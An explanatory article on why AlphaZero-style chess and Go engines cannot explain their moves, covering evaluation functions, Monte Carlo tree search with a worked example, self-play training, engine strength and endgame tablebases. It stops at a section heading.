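# Why AlphaZero-style game programs do not explain their moves, and the attempts to add language

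## Game programs, and three things an explanation can be

A game engine is a computer program that picks moves in a board game such as chess or Go. The best chess engines have been stronger than any human for years. Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers maintain, is stronger than every human player even on an old or cheap computer, according to its developers. On the largest machines, it examines more than 500 million positions a second. It outputs a move and a number, without reasons. According to the Stockfish FAQ, move labels such as "blunder" or "brilliant" come from chess websites, which derive them from the engine's output.

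Researchers have meanwhile lost much of their interest in making engines stronger. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) notes that the World Computer Chess Championships ended in 2024, after 50 years, because the organisers saw no more research value in stronger engines. It also quotes five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand, who told the chess site Lichess at the 2026 Candidates Tournament that humans can no longer argue with engines. They can still disagree, he said, "but we have lost the ability to explain why". A player can accept or ignore an engine's number but can't answer it, because it comes without an argument.

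Go players met the same difficulty in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the 37th move of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) cites the estimate by AlphaGo's makers that a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing that move. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on it. Nobody wrote strategic advice into these two programs, so there is none to look up. Researchers now attach language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to game engines to get comments in plain words. Whether such a comment explains anything depends on what counts as an explanation.

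### Positions, search and scores

Much of the basic vocabulary appears in Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon defines a position as the placement of the pieces, the side to move, and the parts of the game's history that matter under the rules: whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects the right to castle), what the last move was, and how long ago someone last captured or moved a pawn. A legal move is one that the rules allow in that position, and a typical position offers about 30. Each leads to a new position with its own legal moves, and the whole branching structure is the game tree. One move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities. For a game of 40 moves a side, Shannon estimated 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that calculated a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to get through them. The tree of Go is wider,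 because the board has 361 points and a player can legally place a stone on nearly any empty one.

An engine therefore searches part of the tree and estimates the rest. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. That makes nine final positions, and each gets a score, which is high if White stands well. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. That lowest score is +1 after one of White's moves, and −7 and −6 after the other two, so White plays the move that leads to +1. This move and Black's best reply form the principal variation, the line of best play for both sides, and +1 becomes the score of the starting position.

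Programmers measure the length of such lines in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. According to the Stockfish FAQ, an engine that looked at every move would not get past a depth of eight or perhaps ten plies, even at millions of positions a second. Stockfish goes far deeper by discarding most of the tree. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered an average of about 1.5 moves per ply. Because it discards so much, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a slower, complete search would have found.

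The score at the end of a line comes from the evaluation, a function that takes a position and returns a number without searching further. (Engines also use "evaluation" for the score the search returns.) Chess programmers traditionally gave it in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, so that 100 centipawns, or +1.00, meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. Stockfish's developers now scale the number so that +1.00 means a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. Lichess uses a different conversion, also used by Cui and colleagues, in which a score of c centipawns becomes 1/(1 + e^(−0.00368c)), so +1.00 becomes 59 percent. An evaluation is thus a forecast, and what it forecasts depends on who is playing and under what conditions. Go has no pawns, and Go engines usually report a probability of winning or a lead in points.

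Playing strength is measured by Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. Equal players expect half the points each, a player rated 100 Elo higher expects about 64 percent, and one rated 400 higher expects about 91 percent. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo on version 18, and a 44-point lead predicts a score of roughly 56 percent in a match between the two. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of opponents. Version 15.1 was rated above 4000 on some engine lists, but that figure can't be compared with a grandmaster's 2800, which comes from games against other humans. To connect the two scales, a human would have to score at least a few wins and draws against Stockfish.

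### Two ways to score a position

Shannon's paper also contains an early hand-written evaluation. It counts several things for each side, subtracts Black's count from White's, multiplies each difference by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In symbols the score is Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where aᵢ is White's count of item i, bᵢ is Black's and wᵢ is the weight. Shannon's rough weights, in pawns, were these, with room for further terms:

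| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| King (so large that checkmate outweighs everything else) | 200 |
| Each queen | 9 |
| Each rook | 5 |
| Each bishop or knight | 3 |
| Each pawn | 1 |
| Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn (three kinds of weak pawn) | −0.5 |
| Each legal move available | 0.1 |

Anyone can read this formula term by term. A queen counts for nine pawns, and ten extra legal moves make up for one missing pawn. Shannon offered it as an illustration and warned that such principles hold only statistically and that probably every one has counterexamples.

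For years Stockfish ran on a much refined version of the same idea. *Chess*, a university course page (Cafiero, 2026), reprints part of the code, which has one line per term: piece values, pawn structure, mobility, threats, passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), space, and king safety.

A learned evaluation is instead a neural network, which takes the position as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and sends the results to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, change with every position, while the weights stay fixed after training. The last layer returns the score, which in AlphaZero runs from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). A 2021 ChessBase article contrasts this single number with the named concepts of the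 older Stockfish. None of the network's millions of weights is labelled with a concept such as "king safety".

For a few years Stockfish contained both kinds of evaluation. A code change of June 2021, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) records, comes with a printout of the two for a single position, in which Black is a pawn up. The hand-written part looks like this, in pawns and from White's side, with the weights for the middlegame:

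| Term | Score (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 |
| Threats | −0.46 |
| King safety | −0.27 |
| Mobility | +0.83 |
| Space | +0.37 |
| Seven other terms together | +0.01 |
| Total | −1.03 |

After some further adjustments, the evaluation comes to −1.00, so Black is better. A reader can dispute individual items, for instance by arguing that White's mobility deserves more than 0.83.

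The network scores the same board at +1.54, so White is better. The printout splits this score into a "material" part, which favours Black by 0.57, and a "positional" part, which favours White by 2.12. It does not break down the positional part any further. The patch also estimates what each piece is worth to the network by taking the piece off the board and scoring the position again. By this estimate, White's queen is worth 12.4 pawns and Black's about 5. This is useful to know, but it doesn't explain what makes White's queen so much better than Black's.

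Stockfish's developers chose how to evaluate positions by playing strength, and in version 16.1 they dropped the hand-written evaluation altogether. The network in version 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish therefore lacks readable reasons for its moves, just as AlphaZero and Leela do.

The older engines could also explain their moves only in a limited way. The table accounts for the score of one position, but the engine's choice of move depended on the scores of a great many positions at the ends of lines, often a dozen or more plies away. A player who asked why it had moved a knight could get, at best, an itemised score for a position that never arose on the board.

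### Justification, causal account, instruction

Someone who asks why an engine made a move may want a justification, which explains why the move is good, or a causal account, which explains what in the program produced it. A student or a coach usually wants instruction, which is judged by whether the reader plays better afterwards.

A simple case shows how much these can differ. White's king stands on g1 and the rooks on a1 and f1. The e-file is open, meaning it has no pawns. A black bishop and a black knight both attack White's pawn on f2, which only the king and the f1 rook defend. The engine moves the rook from a1 to e1, and a commentator writes that the rook takes the open file.

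The comment is true, and "rooks belong on open files" is one of the maxims Shannon listed. But it is a poor justification because it applies equally well to moving the other rook to e1, which loses a pawn. Once that rook leaves f1, only the king guards f2 and Black captures there, so a justification has to mention f2.

But the point about f2 may not be why the engine chose its move. The engine may have passed over the f1 rook because its evaluation gave the resulting position a lower score, without its search reaching the capture. With a hand-written evaluation, one can test the commentator's version by deleting the bonus for rooks on open files and running the engine again. If it still plays the move, the choice did not depend on the bonus. A learned network has no such bonus to delete, so the evidence has to come from experiments on its activations.

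As instruction, the comment doesn't help a player who already knows the maxim, and a player who doesn't may still pick the wrong rook next time. The remark about f2 looks more helpful, but only a trial that tests readers on new positions can show whether it is. A rule can also be useful for teaching even when it is a poor justification for a move. The maxim about open files has many exceptions, but beginners who follow it probably still play better than beginners who have never heard of it.

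Press and Golubev give an example of an empty comment, "Black has a pawn on d6." In one of their test positions, the engine's best move was a pawn capture on d4 and its second choice was a queen capture on b5. The comment was true of the sample positions that followed the best move and false of those that followed the second choice. But it was equally true of nearby positions in which the player had started with the best move and then lost the advantage with a later move, so the pawn had little to do with the advantage. Their test concerns justification, and they state that it does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

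Cui and colleagues aim to instruct players, and they score a description of a plan by the results of a player who follows it. They are dissatisfied with the two things researchers can most easily take from an engine. The search tree is accurate but far too cumbersome to read, while a concept such as "fork" or "king safety" is readable but does not tell a player what to do. A principal variation is short enough, but it covers only one of the opponent's possible replies at each turn, and there may be about 35.

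The causal question also applies when language models explain moves. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) is about whether a model's comment on its own move fits the preference behind the choice or is a fluent story made up afterwards. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of 84 groups of chess studies, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) also treat faithfulness to the decision process as a separate category. But they put the correctness and usefulness of explanations in a single category, and the example of the two rooks suggests that these need to be separated too.

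Human players are an uncertain standard for explanations. Anand told the podcast Conversations with Tyler that as an intuitive player he very often found the correct move and did not really know why. Still, researchers can ask humans about their thinking, as the psychologist Adrian de Groot did with the world champions Max Euwe and Alexander Alekhine. He built a theory of chess thinking on what masters told him. Nobody can interview AlphaZero, but researchers can run it through hundreds of thousands of games and store every activation, as ChessBase points out, whereas recordings from a human brain are only partial.

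## How self-play and tree search reach superhuman strength

AlphaZero chooses its moves using a neural network and a tree search. The search uses the network to choose which continuations to examine, and the network learns from what the search finds. DeepMind gave the program only the rules of chess and started the network with random weights, so the first games were nonsense. After four hours of training, the program was stronger than the best chess engine of the time.

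### The loop, step by step

The loop starts from a board position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network's input for chess as 119 grids with one number for each square. Twelve grids show where each side's six kinds of piece stand, and two record whether the position has occurred before. The program supplies these 14 grids for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112. The remaining seven grids hold facts such as the side to move and castling rights.

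The network computes a policy p and a value v from this input. The policy has an entry for each of 4,672 conceivable moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways of moving from each). The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and scales up the rest to add up to one. The value is the expected result for the side to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with a draw at 0.

AlphaZero chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of continuations one position at a time, rather than immediately playing the move with the highest policy probability. The name "Monte Carlo" is left over from older Go programs, which evaluated a position by playing quick, partly random games from it to the end. AlphaZero uses the network's value instead.

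The tree begins with the current position, the root. For every legal move a in a position s, the program stores three numbers. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the policy gave the move. N(s,a) is the visit count, and Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move. A simulation walks down from the root, and at each position it takes the move with the largest

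Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) is the number of visits to the position and c is a constant. The formula is a variant of an older rule called PUCT. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, took it almost unchanged from the original AlphaGo for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program of 2017 that came just before AlphaZero. The first term is high for moves that have gone well so far. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. Each visit to a move shrinks the move's own bonus, while each visit to a different move slightly enlarges it, so a neglected move eventually gets its turn. With more and more simulations the bonus matters less and the average value decides.

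The walk ends at a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates it once. Its policy supplies the priors for the moves from there, and the program passes its value back up the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average of all the values found below it. The value's sign flips at each level because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. If the game is over at that position, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's value.

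After 800 simulations (AlphaGo Zero used 1,600), the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities π. During training it picks its move at random according to π, which gives the games some variety, while in matches it plays the move with the most visits. In self-play, the same program then chooses the opponent's move in the same way, and the two sides alternate until the game ends with a result z.

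Each position of the finished game goes into the training data together with its π and z. The network's weights θ then change by small steps in the direction that reduces the loss

(z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast. If the value was 0.3 and the player went on to win, the term contributes 0.49. The second adds up, over all moves, the search's probability times the negative logarithm of the policy's probability, and it is smallest when the two distributions agree. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which keeps the network from fitting noise in the training data too closely. In AlphaGo Zero, λ was 0.0001. The next games use the adjusted network.

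### Twenty simulations worked through

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The policy gives A a prior of 0.60, B 0.27 and C 0.13. To keep the arithmetic short, every visit to A or B returns the value 0 and every visit to C returns +0.8. The network therefore likes the best move least. Let c be 1, let Q be 0 for a move without visits, and let N(s) include the network's evaluation of the root itself, so that N(s) is 1 when the first simulation starts and 2 when the second does. (Silver and colleagues sum only the visits to the moves, which makes every bonus zero in the first simulation.)

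In simulation 3, A has two visits already and scores 0.60 × √3 / 3 = 0.346. B has none and scores 0.27 × √3 / 1 = 0.468, so the search tries B. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Simulation | A | B | C | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.270 | 0.130 | A |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.382 | 0.184 | A |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.468 | 0.225 | B |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.270 | 0.260 | A |
| 5 | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.291 | A |
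| 6 | 0.294 | 0.331 | 0.318 | B |
| 7 | 0.317 | 0.238 | 0.344 | C |
| 8 | 0.339 | 0.255 | 0.984 | C |
| 20 | 0.537 | 0.402 | 0.842 | C |

C gets its first visit in simulation 7, when its bonus of 0.13 × √7 = 0.344 has just overtaken A's. That visit returns +0.8, so C's score in simulation 8 is 0.8 + 0.13 × √8 / 2 = 0.984. The search selects C in that simulation and in every later one through the twentieth. The final visit counts are 4, 2 and 14. Dividing them by 20 gives the new policy target: 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70.

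The policy term of the loss for this position is −(0.20 ln 0.60 + 0.10 ln 0.27 + 0.70 ln 0.13) = 1.66. It would fall to 0.80 if the policy matched the target exactly. One training step moves the weights only slightly in that direction, because the same step also has to fit thousands of other positions. If the network did learn the target in full and the position came up again, the priors would be 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, and all of the first 20 simulations would go to C. In a real tree, those simulations would examine the opponent's replies to C and the answers to those replies, which the first search explored much less.

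In a real search, a move's value is not fixed, and searching deeper can lower it. If the second visit to C had ended in a position worth −0.6, because the opponent had a strong reply, Q for C would have dropped to (0.8 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.1. C's score in simulation 9 would then have been 0.1 + 0.13 × 3 / 3 = 0.23, against 0.36 for A, and the search would have gone back to A.

A's share of 0.20 in the target is weak evidence of how good A is. The search visited A four times because the old policy favoured it, and all four visits came before the search had tried C.

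### Why the improvement accumulates

A search usually finds better moves than the policy it starts from because it combines hundreds of evaluations, some of them of positions several moves ahead. Silver and colleagues therefore call it a policy improvement operator. Training stores the result in the network's weights, so that a single pass through the network gives roughly the moves that previously required a search. The next search starts from these better priors and gets further.

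At first the network's weights are random, so its evaluations are noise. The first real information comes from the rules, which give every finished game a true result. Near the end of a game, the search reaches finished positions, so the network can first learn which late positions are won. Searches from slightly earlier positions then reach positions the network has learned to evaluate, and so on back towards the opening. AlphaGo Zero's games fit this account only loosely, because they show it gaining skills rather than mastering stages of the game. After three hours of training it grabbed stones like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it played with the basics of territory and of which groups of stones live or die.

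The search can also fail to improve the policy. When all values are equal, it divides its visits in proportion to the priors, so it first tries a move with a prior of 0.001 at about the thousandth simulation. A search of 800 simulations would never try that move, and even if it won the game, it would stay out of the training data. DeepMind therefore blended random numbers into the priors at the root during self-play, with a weight of 25 percent in AlphaGo Zero. Earlier researchers had also worried that a program trained against itself might cycle through the same strategies or forget what it had learned. To guard against this, AlphaGo Zero used a new network for self-play only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games against the current best. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights, and its strength still rose steadily.

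Silver and colleagues also measured how much of AlphaGo Zero's strength is in the network itself. The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the move its policy ranked first. The network alone was 2,130 points weaker, but its rating was close to that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 (3,144), which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

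### AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned to imitate human experts, then played against itself. AlphaGo Zero started without human games and used one network for policy and value instead of two. After 36 hours of training, it was stronger than the version that had played Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0, using four of Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs) while the older version used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60 to 0 online in January 2017.

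For comparison, DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi in December 2017, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full evaluation a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero's value estimate accounts for draws, which AlphaGo Zero could ignore, and it doesn't use the symmetry of the Go board. The method is general, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and that the chess network can't play Go well.

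| Program | Training time | Self-play games | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 800 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 800 |

During AlphaZero's nine hours of chess training, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate about 1,360 games a second. A single chip would have needed around five years to generate the same number of games. AlphaZero's Go network took 13 days to train.

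In their 2018 match, AlphaZero and Stockfish each had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It scored 57.5 percent of the points, which corresponds to a lead of a little over 50 Elo. That is not much more than Stockfish has recently gained from one major version to the next. AlphaZero also won 91.2 percent of its games against the shogi engine Elmo and 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero.

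AlphaZero searched far fewer chess positions than Stockfish, 60,000 a second against 60 million. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it searched about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network made up for this by steering the search towards promising lines. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's own summary of the results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) put the number of positions considered per decision at hundreds for a human grandmaster, tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for conventional engines.

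AlphaZero's search still needs the rules of the game to determine which position follows from a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a move and computes the next hidden state, and a third computes the policy and the value from each hidden state. The search then runs through hidden states instead of board positions. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, for which nobody had written down the rules in a usable form. Training requires only that the hidden states lead to accurate forecasts of moves, results and rewards. A person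 can set up any position from AlphaZero's search tree and look at it, but MuZero's hidden states need not correspond to a legal position or contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

### Engine strength in 2026

AlphaZero and the version of Stockfish it beat differed in both evaluation and search, so the match could not show which difference decided it. Stockfish used hand-written evaluation terms and an alpha-beta search, which scores a position as in Shannon's example but skips branches that cannot change the result. Silver and colleagues saw an advantage in AlphaZero's search because it averages evaluations. A neural network sometimes makes large errors, and in an alpha-beta search a single one can travel up the tree and become the root's score, whereas averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

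Stockfish's later history is a reason not to make too much of this. Its developers kept the alpha-beta search and replaced the evaluation. In 2020, Stockfish 12 adopted a type of small network, taken from shogi programs, that runs fast on ordinary processors. It won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11. The network's training draws on Leela's data, so it also benefits indirectly from AlphaZero-style self-play. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes the two designs that remain: a small network that only evaluates positions, used with a conventional search, and a large one that also supplies a policy to guide an MCTS.

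The first design, Stockfish's, is ahead. In the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition for chess engines, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero by 57.5 points to 42.5, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish by almost exactly the same margin in 2018. Leela missed the 2026 final, where Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 to 41 and won its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

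Leela has become much stronger too. Its developers replaced AlphaZero's convolutional network, in which each layer combines the numbers from neighbouring squares, with a transformer, the design behind language models. In a transformer, any square can draw on any other directly, which suits a game where a bishop in one corner can attack a rook in the opposite one. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared two networks of almost equal size inside the full engine and found that the transformer added more than 100 Elo. Versions of Leela with such networks won one TCEC knockout cup and two TCEC Swiss tournaments in which Stockfish also played, although Stockfish has won the cups and Swiss events since.

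Monroe and colleagues trained their network on games that an earlier Leela had already played against itself, instead of running the whole loop again. Leela had searched about 600 positions per move in those games, and the new network learned from the visit counts and the game results. In early trials, it made almost no difference whether a convolutional network or a transformer had guided the search. The new network learns to reproduce the outcome of the search, but it can use different computations to do so.

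### Playing without a search

If training stores the search's improvements in the network, the network should play well even without search. The program can then either play the policy's first choice, which takes one evaluation, or evaluate the position after each legal move and pick the best, which takes 20 or more. Monroe and colleagues tested both methods in a tournament that also included a network of 270 million parameters (weights), which Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind had trained in 2024 on Stockfish's evaluations. The tournament used that network's rating of 2299 as the reference point for the other ratings.

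| Network | Policy's first choice | Best value after each move |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, transformer, 191 million parameters | 2374 | 2466 |
| Leela, convolutional, 195 million parameters | 2096 | 2168 |
| Google DeepMind, 270 million parameters | – | 2299 |

Researchers disagree about how strong that is in human terms. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describe a recent Leela network as near-superhuman without search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" to "grandmaster". They point out that the DeepMind agent rated 2299 in the engine tournament was rated 2895 against humans in blitz (very fast games) on Lichess. Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster there at 2730, so "grandmaster" seems fair at that speed. But nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where humans make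 fewer mistakes and the network gains nothing from the extra time.

Conversion between rating scales is also unreliable. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, entered an older Leela network in a similar engine tournament, where it was rated 2268, close to the DeepMind agent. On Lichess, its blitz rating was only 2099. Part of the difference may be because they had it choose its first five moves partly at random.

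Miłosz and colleagues also question whether a network that will play without search should learn from visit counts. They argue that the counts are a noisy guide to the best move, as with the 0.20 for move A above, and that the training games were played with search. A network playing without it makes different mistakes and reaches positions that those games seldom contain. They therefore trained Leela's released network further by having it play against itself without tree search, rewarding it only for game results. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9 percent of a set of 100,000 chess puzzles, up from 93.9, but its playing strength had hardly changed.

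A comparison run trained only on puzzles improved the most at tactics but lost roughly 260 Elo in games, so better puzzle-solving does not always mean better play. Self-play without tree search produced only a small gain, which suggests that search contributes a great deal to the training loop. However, the training lasted only 2,000 steps, compared with AlphaZero's 700,000.

### What the training leaves out

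The loss depends on the result of the game, the visit counts and the size of the weights. None of its terms rewards the network for naming a concept, giving a reason or sorting positions into the categories that human players use. The weight penalty favours small weights, which are no easier to interpret than large ones. Two networks have the same loss if they return the same policy and value for every position and their weights are equally large, even if one computes king safety in a single activation and the other spreads it over thousands.

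The search does not pass on reasons either. In the worked example, the target shifted from A to C because the search got a value of +0.8 from C. The target would have been 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70 whether that value reflected a mating attack or a slightly better endgame. The training data include the position, the target and the result of the game, but not what made C good.

A network can still form human concepts when they help it predict moves and results, and researchers have found many of them in the activations. But it does not necessarily learn them in the order people do. In Go, a ladder is a long diagonal chase that ends with the capture of a group of stones, and beginners learn it in their first lessons. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders surprisingly late, when it already handled much that humans consider advanced. Its designers had no reason to correct this, since the program was winning.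 Such a training loop produces sentences only if someone includes them in the training target, as Bhaskar and colleagues did with a language model that learns from written summaries of its own search.

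## What the search record shows, and why it is often not a reason

Training keeps only the outcome of each search, but a programmer can also store every position in the tree, every value the network returned and the number of visits to each move. This record gives a correct but partial causal account of the move. AlphaZero plays the move because the search visited it most, and the selection formula determines the visits from the priors and values. The record doesn't explain those priors and values, which are outputs of the network. Whether it also justifies the move depends on the positions where its lines of play end.

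### What an engine can print

Leela Chess Zero can list the prior, the visit count and the average value of every legal move. In the worked example of twenty simulations, a reader of this list could at least see that the search selected a different move from the one the policy rated highest.

The program gets the principal variation from the same tree by starting at the root and following the most visited move, then the most visited reply, and so on. The later moves are based on far fewer simulations than the first. If 500 of 800 simulations go to the first move, perhaps 300 of those continue with the main reply and 100 with the answer to it, and a few plies later only four or five may be left. The engine prints all the moves in one row, without showing which of them the search examined thoroughly.

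Stockfish's alpha-beta search has a different gap, because it computes an exact score only for the move it prefers. It usually stops searching each of the others once it has established that the move is no better. To find out how much worse the second-best move is, a player has to request several principal variations, and the engine then takes extra time to search again without its first choice. The player can also enter a move of their own and look at the engine's reply, which is the closest thing an engine offers to an answer to "why not?"

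The preferred line can change while the engine is still calculating. Mackenzie used a printout from Ken Thompson to annotate a game against Belle, the chess machine Thompson built at Bell Labs. On its 21st move, Belle switched between two queen moves five times. If the search had stopped a little earlier, Belle could have chosen the other queen move, with a different line to support it.

### Where the line stops

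Suppose White has the king on g1, the queen on d3, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h3. Black has the king on g8, the queen on d6, a rook on d8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White's best move is to take the queen on d6, even though Black's rook guards it. If the rook takes back, it leaves the back row, and White's rook goes to e8 and gives checkmate.

A second good line starts with the rook check on e8, which leaves Black two legal replies. If Black's rook takes, Black loses the queen, which no longer has a defender. If Black's queen blocks the check on f8, White takes the rook on d8 and again threatens mate.

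Both lines are good justifications. A reader can check them without an engine because they end in checkmate or a gain of material that any chess player understands. But they may not fully explain why the program chose the move. The network might have given the queen capture a prior of 90 percent before any search, in which case the search only confirmed the move that the policy already ranked highest.

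Now suppose that few pieces have been traded, neither side can win anything by force, and an engine moves a knight from d2 to f1. Its line is 14 plies long, ends with most of the pieces still on the board, and scores +0.31. The second choice, a pawn move, scores +0.24. The line shows where the knight goes next, which may suggest a plan. But the only support for choosing the knight move over the pawn move is a difference of 0.07 between two positions a dozen plies away. If the player sets up the first of them and asks why White is better there, the engine runs a new search and returns another line with another number. In AlphaZero's kind of search, the score is an average over hundreds of positions, so there is no single final position to examine.

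The player can end this regress only at a checkmate, a draw under the rules or a position they can judge unaided. Mackenzie's notes give an example of the last. At one point, the later engine Fritz put White ahead by 0.99 pawns and Belle by 0.46, and the figures don't show which engine was right. A few moves later, White had a rook for a bishop and a pawn. The engines then gave 0.56 and 0.53, and Mackenzie could add that players conventionally count this advantage as half a pawn.

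### AlphaGo's move 37

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, was a quiet move in this sense. AlphaGo put a black stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board, capturing nothing and making no immediate threat. Fan Hui, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version, found the move odd at first and then beautiful, and said he had never seen a human play it.

The estimate that a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing the move came from the program's own policy. David Silver of DeepMind found this when he looked up the calculation after the game. A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says the move went against all conventional teaching.

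Google DeepMind says AlphaGo's training began with expert games, so the figure is a forecast about human players. It explains why the spectators were surprised, but not why AlphaGo chose the move, because a low prior counts against a move in the search. The figure also doesn't show that the move was good. A Go board that early in the game has more than 300 empty points, and no expert would think of playing on most of them, so many plainly bad moves must have had probabilities just as low.

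Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that Move 37 must have had a very high average value in the search to overcome its low prior. In AlphaGo, this value came partly from the value network and partly from quick playouts like those in older Go programs. Bailey also understands the search and the playouts to involve random sampling. If so, the same program with the same weights might have chosen a different move on a second run.

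That takes the causal account only one step further, to a high average of forecasts and playout results. Lee Sedol said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine based on probability calculation until he saw this move and decided it was creative. The calculation behind the move still consisted of probabilities and averages, and anyone who wanted a justification had to work it out from the stones on the board.

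### Perfect play without a neural network

The network may not be to blame for all this. Endgame databases, also called tablebases, are a useful comparison because they contain no network and no estimates. They cover positions with only a few pieces left, and a program computes them backwards from the end of the game.

Take White as the side trying to win. The program lists every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It first marks the positions in which White has given checkmate. Then it marks every position from which White can move to one of these as won in one move. A position with Black to move counts as lost if all of Black's legal moves lead to positions already marked as won for White. The program repeats the last two steps until a full pass adds nothing. If W(p) is the number of moves White needs from position p and B(q) the number White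 still needs when Black is to move in q, then

W(p) = 1 + min B(q) and B(q) = max W(r)

where q runs over the positions White can reach from p, and r over those Black can reach from q. B is 0 at checkmate. White picks the shortest path and Black the longest. White can't force a win from any position left unmarked. In the finished table, anyone can look up a position and find the result, the distance to the end and every best move.

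Thompson computed such a table for king and queen against king and rook. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, he did it to settle a dispute with the chess master David Levy, who had questioned whether it was feasible. Players knew the ending was a win for the queen. With best play, she needs at most 31 moves to capture the rook or give mate. Thompson's friends invited strong players at a tournament in New Jersey to play the ending against the database. The players said it was quite easy, but they repeatedly failed to win.

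The best-known example is Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. According to the encyclopedia article *Computer chess*, Browne agreed to a draw after 45 moves in his first attempt because he could not win the rook in the remaining five. He was still 17 moves from checkmate. He studied the ending for a week, tried again from a position that the queen can win in 30 moves, and captured the rook on move 50, just within the limit.

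Wins become much longer with more pieces. A six-piece position, counting the kings, can take 243 moves to win. In 2006, Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a seven-piece position in which best play needs 517 moves to reach a simpler won ending. The complete seven-piece databases contain a forced checkmate in 549.

A principal variation for that win runs 549 moves and ends in checkmate, so it passes the test that the knight move to f1 failed. But it is a poor justification because it covers only one defence. If the defender has just two reasonable replies at each move, ten moves produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lines. A database avoids this growth by storing each position once, however many lines lead to it. The justification is then complete, but it is a table with millions or billions of entries.

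### Michie's human window

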